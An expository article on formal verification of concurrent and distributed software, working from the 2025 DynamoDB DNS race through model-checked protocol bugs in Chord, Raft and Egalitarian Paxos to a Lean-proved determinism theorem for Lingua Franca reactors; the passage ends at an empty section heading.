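# Formal verification of distributed and multi-agent AI software, and what machine-checked semantics add to its reliability

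## Concurrent and timed software, and the ways of checking it

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program or its design behaves correctly in every case that its mathematical model allows. It matters most for concurrent software, whose parts run at the same time and affect one another. Such software can fail because of the order in which events happen, even when each part works as intended on its own. In machine-checked verification, people write a mathematical definition of everything a program can do, called a formal semantics, and a computer checks each step of the reasoning based on it.

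### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company, lost their connection to DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on this database. The connection failed because DynamoDB's regional name had an empty entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns names into the numerical addresses that computers connect to.

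AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how it came to be empty. Two kinds of program maintain the entry. A Planner watches the load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many servers, and periodically writes a new plan that lists the load balancers to use and their weights. Enactors copy the plans into the directory. Three Enactors do the same work independently in three separate zones, so that updates continue if one of them fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. When it has finished, it deletes plans much older than its own. On that night the steps fell in this order:

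1. One Enactor checked its plan and started work, but then had to retry several updates and fell far behind.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor applied one of the newer plans everywhere and began its clean-up.
4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional entry and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had succeeded long before, and it did not check again.
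5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in force, and every address for the regional name disappeared.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later gave a conference talk on the outage, and Kazuya published an automatic transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors used a lock to take turns, and one of them failed to get it several times in a row, waiting after each attempt. The designers had allowed for an older plan overwriting a newer one, since the next update would correct it. They had never considered a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it. The next update then failed because every update also had to save a pointer to the plan it replaced, in case an operator wanted to go back, and that plan no longer existed. Installing a plan and saving the pointer had to succeed together or not at all, so no Enactor could install anything,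 and engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

They restored it at 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure, but the effects on other AWS services lasted into the afternoon. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) puts the whole disruption at over 15 hours and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. The case is instructive because, as Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out, the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing update and the rollback pointer were all meant to make the service more reliable.

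### Two processes and one record

A much smaller program can fail in nearly the same way. Suppose a record holds the number of servers in use, currently 10, and two processes each want to add one. A process is a running program, or part of one, that carries out its own steps in sequence. Each process first reads the record, then writes back the number it read plus one. If one process finishes before the other starts, the record ends at 12. If both read before either writes, both write 11 and one update is lost. The four steps can occur in six orders, of which two give 12 and four give 11.

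This is a race, meaning that the result depends on the relative order of steps in different processes. It also makes the program nondeterministic, since the same inputs can lead to different behavior. The record could also be on a third machine, which the processes reach by sending messages that arrive after a delay they do not control. The race is then the same, but there is more time between the read and the write for something to go wrong. In the outage, the first Enactor's age check corresponded to the read.

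Programmers usually prevent such races with a lock, which only one process can hold at a time. If each process takes the lock before reading and releases it after writing, the record always ends at 12. But a lock helps only if it covers everything from the read to the write. The Enactors had locks, but they did the age check before waiting for them.

Locks can themselves cause deadlock, in which processes wait for each other forever. Suppose each process must also update a log, which has its own lock. If one process locks the record and then the log, while the other locks the log and then the record, each can end up holding the lock the other needs. Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang (2026), in *REINS*, found a deadlock in a Mozilla system library, where two threads (processes that share memory) took the locks on a job queue and a timer queue in opposite orders.

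The lost update and the deadlock break two different kinds of promise. "When both processes have finished, the record holds 12" is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. "Both processes finish" is a liveness property, a statement that something good eventually happens. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, makes the distinction exact; Leslie Lamport designed TLA+, a widely used language for describing concurrent systems. A state gives a value to every variable, and a behaviour is an infinite sequence of states, s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → …, in which a program that has halted repeats its last state for ever. Then:

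- *P* is a safety property if a behaviour satisfies *P* exactly when every finite beginning of it does, each beginning being continued by repeating its last state.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can continue in some way that satisfies *P*.

An engineer can therefore point to the first step that breaks a safety property, but no step breaks a liveness property, because however long the wait has been, what the property requires could still happen. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property of behaviours is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

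The outage included both a safety failure and a liveness failure. The system violated the safety property "the plan in force is never deleted" at 11:48 p.m. The liveness property "a new plan eventually takes effect" would have stayed false without human help. Operators would rather have a new plan take effect "within one minute" than "eventually". This stronger requirement is a safety property, because if no new plan has taken effect when the minute ends, the system has violated it. Stating it requires a model with a clock.

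Despite the theorem, engineers find that these two categories don't cover everything they worry about. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai of AWS point to metastable failures, in which a trigger pushes a system into a bad condition that persists until somebody reduces the load. Something similar happened later the same night. Once DynamoDB was back, the software that manages AWS's physical servers tried to renew its leases on all of them. There were so many servers that leases expired before the work was complete, and retries lengthened the queue. Engineers got the system working again by throttling new work and restarting machines. Brooker and Desai use simulation for questions like this, where the answer depends on load and probability.

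### Why testing covers so little

The two-step processes have six possible orders, and the number grows quickly with more steps or processes. Two processes of 10 steps each can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways, and three can interleave in 30!/(10!)³, or about 5.55 trillion. Testing a thousand of these 5.55 trillion orders a second would take about 176 years, and real programs run for millions of steps.

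In an ordinary test, the operating system and the network determine the order of events, and repeating the test mostly repeats the common orders. Howard said of the DynamoDB race that a unit test might run a million times without producing the sequence that triggers it. He added that if the test did fail once, a tired engineer might press "retry", see it pass, and attribute the failure to a temporary fault.

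Still, the raw counts make testing look more hopeless than it is. Most of those trillions of orders differ in ways that have no bearing on the bug. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, measure a bug by its depth: the smallest number of "this step before that one" constraints that suffice to trigger it. The lost update has depth 2, because each process must read before the other writes. Their scheduler gives the threads random priorities, always runs the highest-priority thread that is able to run, and lowers the priority of the running thread at *d* − 1 randomly chosen moments. With *n* threads and *k* steps in total, each run finds a given bug of depth *d* with probability at least

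1 / (*n* × *k*^(*d*−1)).

For a lost update between two 10-step processes, whose steps can interleave in 184,756 orders, that is at least a 1 in 40 chance per run. Kulahcioglu Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, likewise observe that the order of a few events is enough to expose many bugs in concurrent systems.

The guarantee weakens fast as depth and program length grow. The DynamoDB race needed at least three ordering constraints: the old plan was checked before the new plan arrived, the old plan arrived after the new one, and the deletion came after that. It also needed a delay long enough for the old plan to count as very old. Burckhardt and colleagues also assume that the tester already has an input on which the bug can occur.

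Zhang and colleagues ran six controlled schedulers for five hours on each of 75 programs, which contained 1,500 planted concurrency bugs in total. Purely random scheduling triggered 439. Their own tool, in which a language model reads the code and proposes execution orders to try, did best with 769, or about 51%. Some of the missed bugs need different input data, and every tool had to work with one fixed input per program. The better tools were also still finding bugs when time ran out. However, every planted bug caused a crash, and the tool does not look for silent errors, such as a record that ends at 11 when it should hold 12.

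The same tool also found six previously unknown bugs in Mozilla's code, one of which closely resembles the DynamoDB race. A thread in Firefox's JavaScript engine counted the remaining blocks of code while holding a lock, released the lock, and only then set a flag based on the count. If another thread added a block in between, the flag was wrong, the engine skipped a bounds check, and the program could crash.

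### What each method establishes

Reasoning about all the orders at once requires a mathematical object that contains them all. This is usually a transition system, which consists of a set of states, including the starting states, and the steps between them. For the two processes without a lock, a state records the number in the record, how far each process has got, and the number each has read but not yet written back. Only 12 such states are reachable from the start. Different orders often pass through the same state, so there can be far fewer states than runs. Two 10-step processes have 184,756 interleavings but only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, though the possible values of their variables multiply the number of states.

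Verification also requires a specification, a formal statement of what the system must do and what it may assume about its surroundings. Here it would require the record to hold 12 when both processes have finished, assuming that each read and each write happens in one indivisible step and that nothing else accesses the record.

Testing checks the real program, but only on the runs that were tried. A failed test is strong evidence of a bug because it comes from the code itself, but a passed test gives little evidence about orders of events that did not occur. Engineers at AWS make tests more likely to find bugs by injecting faults and by running a whole distributed system inside a simulator that controls thread order, timing and message delivery.

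In model checking, a program searches every reachable state of a model for a violation. *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) uses AWS's public account of the outage to model one Planner and two Enactors in the model checker Spin. Spin reported a run that breaks the rule after storing 23,201 states. In that run, the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2. The slower one then applies plan 3, and the faster one resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3.

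Younas acknowledges that he knew what to look for, and it is easy to write a model in which the fault cannot occur. A second reconstruction, *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), began with a version in which an Enactor did all its work in one indivisible step, so no race was possible. The race appeared only when the modeller split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. A clean result from a model checker therefore applies only to the model at its chosen size and level of detail.

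A proof can cover systems of any size. Suppose any number of processes each add one to the record in the version with the lock. At every moment, the record equals 10 plus the number of processes that have written, and any process that has read but not yet written holds the lock and has the record's current value. This condition is called an inductive invariant because it is true at the start and every possible step keeps it true. It therefore holds in every reachable state. In a machine-checked proof, people write the definitions and the argument in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Even then, the result is guaranteed only if every process uses the lock.

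AWS had many formal models of other parts of DynamoDB, but none of this one. Howard's team built one in TLA+ after the outage and found that the original design was correct. Over the years, the code had diverged from the design in small details, and this introduced the race. Checking a model at design time would not have prevented the outage by itself, because the model would have passed. To prevent it, someone has to keep checking the code against the model, through comparison, monitoring, or a proof that the model allows every behaviour of the code, which is called refinement.

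### The software in question

Cloud services are the best-documented case, but the same definitions apply wherever several processes act on something they share. Timing is part of correctness in vehicle and robot controllers, since a late braking command may be useless. Some autonomous agents choose their actions based on goals and plans that a programmer wrote explicitly, and new information can reach them partway through a plan.

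The newest case is teams of language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions such as editing a file or sending a message. *CoAgent* (2026) lists Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor among the products that run such agents in parallel, along with Kimi Agent Swarm, which coordinates up to a hundred on one job. These agents read and write the same files, web pages and server configurations. An agent may read a file, spend a long time generating its next action, and then write based on contents that have since changed. *Position* (2026) argues that many failures of these teams are the familiar stale reads and lost updates, made more likely by the long interval between reading and acting. Recovery can also be harder than in a database, which can undo a transaction that went wrong. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that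 an agent's action may be an email or a payment, which cannot be rolled back.

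## Why a precise definition of program behaviour might matter

Searching all the runs of a program, or proving anything about them, requires first defining which steps the program can take. A formal semantics does this for every program in a language at once. Whether that makes software more reliable is a separate question, and much of the case that it does rests on a few well-known protocols that turned out to be wrong.

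### One program, defined three ways

Boehm (2005), in *Threads Cannot Be Implemented As a Library*, uses a program small enough to define completely. Two threads share the variables x and y, and every variable starts at 0:

| Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|
| x = 1 | y = 1 |
| r1 = y | r2 = x |

Two threads share two variables. Each thread writes to one of them and then copies the other into its own variable, r1 or r2. What values can r1 and r2 hold at the end?

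An *operational* semantics lists the steps a program can take. Let σ stand for the memory, meaning the current value of every variable, and let P ∥ Q stand for two threads running side by side. Three rules are enough:

1. ⟨v = e; P, σ⟩ → ⟨P, σ[v ↦ n]⟩, where n is the value of e in σ. A thread whose next statement is an assignment can carry it out. This changes v to n and leaves P, the rest of the thread, still to run.
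2. If ⟨P, σ⟩ → ⟨P′, σ′⟩, then ⟨P ∥ Q, σ⟩ → ⟨P′ ∥ Q, σ′⟩. Any step the left thread can take alone, it can also take beside another thread.
3. If ⟨Q, σ⟩ → ⟨Q′, σ′⟩, then ⟨P ∥ Q, σ⟩ → ⟨P ∥ Q′, σ′⟩, which is the same for the right thread.

While both threads have statements left, rules 2 and 3 both apply, and this is where nondeterminism enters. Using rule 2 twice and then rule 3 twice takes (x, y, r1, r2) through

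(0, 0, 0, 0) → (1, 0, 0, 0) → (1, 0, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 0, 1),

so the program ends with r1 = 0 and r2 = 1. If the right thread runs first, it ends with r1 = 1 and r2 = 0. In the other four orders both writes come before both reads, and r1 and r2 are both 1. No order leaves them both at 0.

A *denotational* semantics assigns a mathematical object to each piece of a program and builds the meaning of the whole from the meanings of its parts. For a sequential program, the object can be a function from the starting memory to the final memory, but this is not enough for a concurrent one. The threads "x = 2" and "x = 1; x = x + 1" compute the same function, yet when each runs alongside "x = 5", the first can leave x at 2 or 5, and the second can also leave it at 6. The object therefore has to record the intermediate steps. One choice is a set of sequences of actions, where P ∥ Q means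 every interleaving of a sequence from P with a sequence from Q. For Boehm's program, this gives six interleavings and the same three results.

An *axiomatic* semantics consists of rules for proving statements about programs, typically of the form {A} program {B}, which means that if A holds at the start and the program finishes, B holds at the end. Here B is "r1 = 1 or r2 = 1", and A can be any condition. Once a thread has written 1 to its shared variable, nothing changes it back. The thread that reads last does so after the other has finished, so it reads 1. The proof works without listing the orders in which the threads' steps can run, so proofs in this style can handle programs with too many orders to list.

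All three definitions rule out r1 = r2 = 0, but Boehm reports that essentially all realistic language implementations with true concurrency allow it. A compiler may swap the two statements in a thread, since neither affects the other within that thread. A processor may hold a write in a buffer while the next read goes ahead. The proof above is valid, but it assumes an idealised machine on which threads take turns, a model known as sequential consistency.

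### The argument

The case for machine-checked semantics has five premises:

1. The behaviour of a concurrent program depends on scheduling, on the order in which messages arrive and on time, and informal descriptions leave these open.
2. People can prove a property only of behaviour that somebody has defined.
3. Definitions and proofs on paper contain errors that experts miss.
4. Checking them by machine exposes many of these errors.
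5. Software with fewer such errors fails less often in use.

The first two premises support having a precise definition, on paper or otherwise. The next two support involving a computer, and the last gives the practical reason for making the effort.

### What C left open

For decades C had no built-in threads, and programmers added them with a library, usually Pthreads. The people who standardised Pthreads considered formal definitions of shared memory and rejected them as "unreadable by the vast majority of programmers". Instead, they gave an informal rule that a program must use locks or similar functions so that no thread reads or changes a memory location while another may be changing it.

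Boehm shows that the rule is circular, because whether a program obeys it depends on the definition that the rule was meant to replace. Suppose one thread runs "if (x == 1) ++y" and another runs "if (y == 1) ++x", with both variables at 0. If the threads take turns, neither condition ever holds, so neither thread writes anything and the program obeys the rule. But a compiler that ignores threads may turn the first line into "++y; if (x != 1) --y", which has the same effect in a program with one thread. If it changes the second line in the same way, both threads write to variables that the other reads, and the program breaks the rule.

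Boehm doubts that this example causes trouble in practice, but two others do. In one, eight one-byte fields share a 64-bit word, with one lock guarding the first field and another guarding the rest. A compiler may merge assignments to the last seven fields into a single write of the whole word, including a previously read value of the first field. If another thread changed that field after the read, its change is lost, even though every thread held the right lock. In the other example, a loop updates a shared variable and takes a lock only when a second thread exists. Some compilers kept the variable in a register and copied it back to memory around the lock calls, which added reads and writes outside the lock. Boehm knew of at least four compilers that had done this, three of them production compilers, and had run into an intermittent failure it caused.

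This is good evidence for the first two premises. A programmer and a compiler writer could both follow the rule and still disagree about what a program did, so a proof that the locks protected the data would have had no firm basis. In 2011, C and C++ adopted memory models that define which of one thread's writes another thread may see and forbid compilers from adding writes like these. The standards state these models in careful English, though, so C's history is more direct evidence for precision than for machine checking.

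### Three protocols that experts believed

Chord, published in 2001, spreads data over many computers without a central server. Each member has a numerical identifier and a pointer to the next member, forming a ring. Members may join or fail at any time, and a repair protocol is supposed to eventually reconnect all the members. The original paper claimed "provable correctness", and in 2011 it won a test-of-time award. A year later, Zave reported in *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* that none of the seven properties claimed as invariants held for the published protocol.

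One of her counterexamples starts with a ring of two members, 25 and 60. Each also keeps a second pointer as a spare, and with only two members, the spare points back to its owner. Members 31 and 19 join, one on each side. The old members update their first pointers but not yet their spares. Then both newcomers fail, the old members fall back on the spares, and each now points to itself. The ring has split into two rings of one member each, and the protocol can never rejoin them.

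Zave also found Chord hard to define, because several papers described different versions and she could not tell from the websites of any of ten implementations which version the code followed. The papers do not specify when repairs should run, but one implementation ran them at a fixed frequency, which might have been enough to make that implementation correct.

Raft keeps identical logs on a group of servers. A leader needs votes from a majority, and an entry counts as committed once a majority has stored it. Any two majorities of the same group share a server, so a new leader always hears of committed entries. Diego Ongaro's 2014 dissertation lets the group add or remove one server at a time, on the reasoning that a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one still overlap. A student term paper by Amos and Zhang (2015), *Specifying and proving cluster membership for the Raft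 distributed consensus algorithm*, contains a run in which this goes wrong:

1. Server 1 leads the group {1, 2, 3, 4}. It starts to add server 5, copies the new membership list to server 5 only, and goes offline.
2. Servers 2, 3 and 4 elect server 2, which removes server 1. The group is now {2, 3, 4}. Server 2 copies this change to server 3, which makes two out of three, so the change is committed.
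3. Server 1 returns, still working from the list {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. It wins the votes of 1, 4 and 5, which is a majority of five, and overwrites the committed change.

Each new list differs from the original by one server, but the two new lists differ from each other by two, so a majority of one, {2, 3}, can have no member in common with a majority of the other, {1, 4, 5}. To repair the protocol, it is enough to require a new leader to commit an entry of its own before it changes the membership.

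The same term paper includes a handwritten proof that Raft never has two leaders in one term, but one of the proof's lemmas is false. According to the lemma, every majority of n − 1 servers overlaps every majority of n + 1. With n = 4, {1, 2} is a majority of three servers and {3, 4, 5} is a majority of five, but the two sets share no server. The paper also reports a fault that the protocol's designer had missed, and that fault involves the same kind of case.

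Egalitarian Paxos (2013) keeps copies of a service consistent without a leader. For each command, the servers agree on which other commands it depends on, and they run commands in an order that respects these dependencies. If the server in charge of a command stops responding, another takes over in a new numbered round, called a ballot. Each server must then remember the latest ballot it has joined and the ballot in which it last voted. Sutra (2019), in *On the correctness of Egalitarian Paxos*, found that both the TLA+ specification and the published code stored only one ballot number.

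In Sutra's example, servers 1 and 2 accept in ballot 2 that command c2 depends on nothing. Server 3 holds an older vote that c2 depends on c1. When server 3 joins ballot 3, its old vote takes on the new ballot number. Server 1 then treats this as the most recent vote and commits it in ballot 4, while server 2 commits c2 with no dependencies. The two copies of the service can then end up in different states.

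By 2025 more than 500 papers had cited Egalitarian Paxos. *Making Democracy Work* (Ryabinin, Gotsman and Sutra, 2025) reported another bug in the protocol, in which two attempts to recover the same command block each other forever. They found that the original paper only sketched the full recovery procedure, and that the existing proofs did not refer to the actual pseudocode. At least two later systems had used the protocol as a ready-made component and so inherited its bugs.

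These cases are strong evidence that experts miss errors on paper. They don't show how common such errors are, because a protocol becomes a case study only after somebody has found a fault in it. *Run Your Research (2012)* used a small sample that was not chosen for known faults. It took nine papers from a 2009 conference on functional programming, rewrote their definitions so a computer could run them, and found mistakes in all nine.

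### What the computer contributed

Machine checking is only one of several activities that can expose these errors, and the cases show them separately. In Raft, Zhang found the bad run by hand while writing the specification with Amos. They also ran a model checker, but only on simple cases, and it found nothing. Having to state every step precisely seems to have exposed the error.

Zave described Chord in about 100 lines of Alloy, a modelling language with a tool that tries every possibility up to a small size. The tool could handle networks of five to eight members, but only runs of fewer than five events, and a typical counterexample had 20 events. Zave found the long runs by working backwards from a broken state, then used the tool to confirm them.

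Egalitarian Paxos is more awkward for the argument, because it shows that a formal definition can be wrong when nobody has checked it thoroughly. Its formal specification contained the bug, although the original paper's pseudocode appears to have been right on this point. There were too many states for the model checker to reach the faulty run in reasonable time, so Sutra wrote the run's 24 steps into the specification and used the checker only to confirm that they were possible.

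The strongest evidence comes from AWS. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath et al., 2015) describes how Tim Rath, who designed DynamoDB's replication, tested it with simulated network faults and long stress tests. He also wrote detailed informal proofs, which uncovered several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and specified the design in a couple of weeks. A model checker running on ten machines found three bugs in this design, some of which took as many as 35 steps to appear. One could lose customers' data after a particular sequence of failures and recoveries. Checking found bugs in five of the six AWS components the article lists.

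In the sixth, a data structure for managing locks, the engineers missed a liveness bug because they had not set the tool to check liveness. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, calls the general problem the specification gap. A proof that code meets its specification does not show that the specification is the one anyone wanted.

These cases provide less evidence about proof assistants than about tools that search for counterexamples. Rossel, Lin and colleagues did, however, find several imprecise definitions when they moved a model of timed programs into Lean (*Provable Determinism for Software in Cyber-Physical Systems*). A corrected version of Chord shows what a proof assistant could add. In *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces*, Zave (2016) gives an informal proof that this version is correct for networks of any size, along with an automated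 check for small ones. She calls the automated check an indispensable guard against human error. Her web page *How to Make Chord Correct* now corrects one step of the informal proof. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step.

### From fewer errors to fewer failures

The last premise is empirical, and some cases support it better than others. Boehm saw a real program fail because C left threads undefined. Sutra's evidence is a constructed run rather than a failure in a deployed system. The Raft bug can occur only with an even number of servers, when competing membership changes and a change of leader happen at about the same time.

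Critics of Zave's work said that implementers had already fixed Chord's obvious flaws and that the rest would almost never matter. David Wetherall, who wrote a public review of her 2012 paper, thought the practical effect was unclear because working systems have to survive worse faults than the model includes, and their operators may simply restart members that lose contact. Zave replied that some published code still had the original flaws and that people had reported Chord implementations to be unreliable. She also observed that failures in distributed systems are so hard to diagnose that nobody really knows their causes. Her reply is a fair challenge to anyone who is sure the flaws are harmless, but it is not evidence that they caused the failures.

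Rare errors matter more in systems that handle more requests. Newcombe and colleagues report that Amazon's storage service S3 was regularly handling 1.1 million requests a second. At that rate, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance per request happens about every 15 minutes. At ten requests a second, it would happen about once every three years.

A second doubt is that real languages and machines deviate from their semantics, as when Boehm's small program ends with two zeros. A proof about the wrong definition can do harm if it persuades people to stop testing. But without a definition, we could not tell whether the two zeros were a bug. The remedy is to define what the machine really does, including its buffers and reorderings, and to connect the proof to the code that runs. This takes extra work that a proof about a design does not include.

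Good testing might also prevent more failures per hour than formal checking. Formal checking found the DynamoDB bugs in a few weeks after heavy testing had missed them, which suggests that it is worthwhile once testing has found the easier bugs. This doesn't show that it is the better use of time in a project that has hardly been tested, where another hour of testing may prevent more failures. Newcombe and colleagues regard testing as absolutely necessary in any case. They also report that engineers got useful results from TLA+ within two or three weeks of starting to learn it, so trying it takes relatively little time.

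The objection that most outages have other causes is harder to answer. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to predict metastable failures, which can occur without any logical error. As an invented example, if the kind of error that formal checking finds causes a tenth of a service's downtime, and checking prevents half of that tenth, total downtime falls by 5%. The debate lacks reliable values for either fraction.

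To measure whether formal models reduce failures, a company could have reviewers who don't know which components were modelled classify its incidents by cause, then compare failures per year of operation between modelled and unmodelled components of similar size, age and rate of change. Matching matters because engineers tend to model the parts they consider most dangerous, which could make modelled components look worse than they are. A fair trial would also spend as many extra engineering hours on better tests for the unmodelled components as on modelling the others. Newcombe and colleagues instead offer the judgement of experienced engineers that they would not have found some bugs without formal methods.

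## The reactor model: timed programs proved to be deterministic

Model checking and proof deal with bad orders of events in a program that allows them. Another approach is to write the program in a model where the scheduler's choices cannot change the result. Rossel and colleagues proved in Lean that the reactor model has this property under stated conditions. The reactor model is a variation on the older and more widely used actor model.

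### Actors and the order of messages

An actor is a process with private memory that handles messages one at a time and can send messages to other actors. Since actors share no variables, two of them cannot overwrite each other's update to the same record, but the order in which messages arrive can still change the result. *High-Performance Deterministic Concurrency using LINGUA FRANCA* (Menard, Chorlian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an account that starts at 0 and refuses any withdrawal that would overdraw it. User A sends a deposit of 20 and user B sends a withdrawal of 10. The account ends at 10 if A's message arrives first, but at 20 if B's does, because it then refuses the withdrawal. The actor model allows either order, so neither result counts as wrong.

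Messages can arrive in an unpredictable order even when they all come from a single sender, unlike the requests of two customers at a real bank. *Deterministic Coordination across Multiple Timelines* (Lohstroh, Bateni and colleagues, 2024) describes an aircraft door that takes two commands from the cockpit: "disarm", which switches off the emergency slide, and "open". The cockpit sends "open" straight to the door, but sends "disarm" through a relay that first checks for a boarding ramp. Even if every connection delivers its own messages in order, "open" can overtake "disarm", and then the slide inflates. Without the relay, in-order delivery would have prevented this, so adding the safety check made the program unsafe.

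Menard and colleagues cite two studies of how often actor programs have such bugs. Bagherzadeh and colleagues studied bugs discussed online for Akka, a popular actor framework, and attributed 14.6% of them to races. Hedden and Zhao traced 3.2% of the reported bugs in 12 production systems to bad message ordering and another 12% to faulty coordination. Most of the ordering bugs came from one project, which already used a tool for finding them, so the other projects may have had more that nobody found.

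### Ports, reactions and tags

Lingua Franca is an open-source language for building programs out of reactors. The programmer writes what each component computes in C, C++, Python, TypeScript or Rust, and uses Lingua Franca only to state how the components connect and when they run.

A reactor has private state variables, input and output ports, and pieces of code called reactions. Each reaction must declare what triggers it, what else it reads and what it may write. Messages travel along declared connections between ports, and an input port accepts at most one connection. The compiler can therefore work out which reactions depend on which without analysing the C or Python inside them. A programmer can create a dependency that the compiler misses by passing a pointer between reactors, but is unlikely to do so by accident.

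Every event has a tag (*t*, *m*), where *t* is a time and *m* is a whole number called the microstep. Tags are ordered by time, and tags with equal times are ordered by microstep. They measure logical time, which is separate from the physical time on a clock. A reaction takes no logical time, however long the processor needs for it, so a message it sends has the same tag as the event that triggered it. Events with equal tags count as simultaneous.

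A reaction schedules a logical action to make something happen later. If it does this at (100 ms, 0) with a delay of 50 ms, the new event has the tag (150 ms, 0). With no delay, the tag is (100 ms, 1), which comes after everything at (100 ms, 0) despite having the same time. Events from outside the program, such as a button press, enter through a physical action. The software that runs the program tags them with the local clock reading. It handles an event only after the clock has passed the event's tag, so an outside event cannot receive a tag that the program has already moved past.

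In a reactor version of the bank, a timer triggers A's deposit at 1 second and another triggers B's withdrawal at 2 seconds. The account handles the deposit first even if A's code runs slowly. If the programmer adds a logical delay of 2 seconds to A's connection, the deposit has a tag of 3 seconds, and the account refuses the withdrawal on every run. If both messages have the same tag, the account's reactions run in the order the programmer declared them.

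With real customers, the tags come from a clock and nobody can predict them. Determinism here means that the same inputs with the same tags always produce the same outputs. Two customers can still race, but the tags record whose request came first, and every component that handles both requests uses that order.

On a standard set of actor benchmarks, Menard and colleagues found that Lingua Franca ran on average 1.86 times as fast as Akka and 1.42 times as fast as CAF, two established actor frameworks. Programmers often accept nondeterminism because they expect it to make parallel programs faster, but these results do not support that expectation.

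### The semantics in Lean

Rossel and colleagues give the model an operational semantics. Its execution states have four parts:

- the reactors, with the current values of their ports, actions and state variables;
- the current tag;
- the progress set, which contains the reactions already dealt with at this tag;
- the scheduled events, recorded as a value for each action and future tag that has one.

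One reaction depends on another if the other belongs to the same reactor and has higher priority, or if the other can write to a port that it reads. Dependence also carries along chains. A reaction may take its turn once the progress set contains everything it depends on. There are then three kinds of step:

1. A skip step applies to a reaction with no trigger present. It adds the reaction to the progress set and changes nothing else.
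2. An exec step applies to a reaction with a trigger present. It runs the reaction, makes the changes that the reaction returns, and adds it to the progress set.
3. A time step applies when the progress set contains every reaction. It moves to the next tag that has a scheduled event, empties the progress set, clears the ports, loads the new values of the actions and keeps the state variables.

Often several reactions could run next, and the rules allow any of them. This represents parallel execution and makes the rules themselves nondeterministic.

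Take the bank with both requests at the same tag. Reaction *a* writes 20 to a port, and reaction *b* writes −10 to another. In the account, *c*₁ applies the deposit and *c*₂ then applies the withdrawal. Here *c*₁ depends on *a*, and *c*₂ depends on *b* and on *c*₁. Two of the possible runs are:

| Reactions processed | *a* goes first | *b* goes first |
|---|---|---|
| none | ports empty, balance 0 | ports empty, balance 0 |
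| one | deposit port 20, balance 0 | withdrawal port −10, balance 0 |
| two | both ports filled, balance 0 | both ports filled, balance 0 |
| three, including *c*₁ | both ports filled, balance 20 | both ports filled, balance 20 |
| all four | both ports filled, balance 10 | both ports filled, balance 10 |

The runs differ after one step but match from the second step on. A third order, *a*, *c*₁, *b*, *c*₂, also ends at 10. The Lean model represents each connection as a small extra reaction that copies a value from one port to another. These reactions raise the number of possible orders from three to ten, but all ten give the same result.

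This would fail if *c*₁ and *c*₂ had no fixed order, since the account could then refuse the withdrawal and end at 20. The theorems therefore apply to *proper* reactors. In a proper reactor, no two reactions write to the same input port. Two reactions in the same reactor must have an order of priority if they can write to the same thing, or if they share a state variable that at least one of them changes. Reactions must also declare only components within their reach.

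The determinism theorem covers all execution states *s*, *s*₁ and *s*₂ over proper reactors. Writing *s* ↓\* *s*₁ for "some sequence of steps leads from *s* to *s*₁", it states:

if *s* ↓\* *s*₁ and *s* ↓\* *s*₂, with tag(*s*₁) = tag(*s*₂) and progress(*s*₁) = progress(*s*₂), then *s*₁ = *s*₂.

The condition on progress is necessary. In the second row of the table, both runs have the same tag but have processed different reactions and are in different states.

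To prove the theorem, Rossel and colleagues first show that every execution alternates between processing all the reactions at one tag and taking a single time step. The proof that a time step has a unique result is easy. For the reactions within a tag, they prove a swap lemma: if two reactions run one after the other and the second does not depend on the first, they can run in the opposite order and lead to the same state. This holds because, in a proper reactor, neither reaction can write anything that the other reads or writes.

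Two runs that process the same reactions from the same state end in the same state. The reaction that goes first in the first run doesn't depend on any of the reactions that precede it in the second, because it could run at the start. Swapping it with the reaction just before it, one swap at a time, moves it to the front of the second run without changing the final state. Repeating this with the remaining reactions turns the second run into the first. In the table, swapping *a* and *b* once is enough.

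The progress theorem concerns finite proper reactors, which have finitely many components. Such a reactor can always take another step until it has finished if and only if no reaction depends on itself, directly or through a chain. If there are no such cycles, either some unprocessed reaction has had all its dependencies processed, or every reaction is done and time can advance. Conversely, suppose that every reaction except *n* has been processed. The next step must then process *n*, which is possible only if *n* does not depend on itself.

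A cycle arises, for example, when two reactions each need the other's output at the same tag. This resembles a deadlock, but the Lingua Franca compiler finds the cycle before the program runs. The programmer can break it by adding a logical delay to one of the connections.

The progress theorem guarantees that a program always has a next step, but not that it ever reaches a later time. A program that keeps scheduling actions with no delay moves from (1 s, 0) to (1 s, 1) to (1 s, 2), never reaches 2 seconds, and stops responding to the outside world. The model also treats the code in a reaction as a mathematical function that always returns a result, so neither theorem covers a reaction that loops forever or one that draws random numbers, as a language model usually does when generating text.

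### What the proof assistant exposed and what the proof omits

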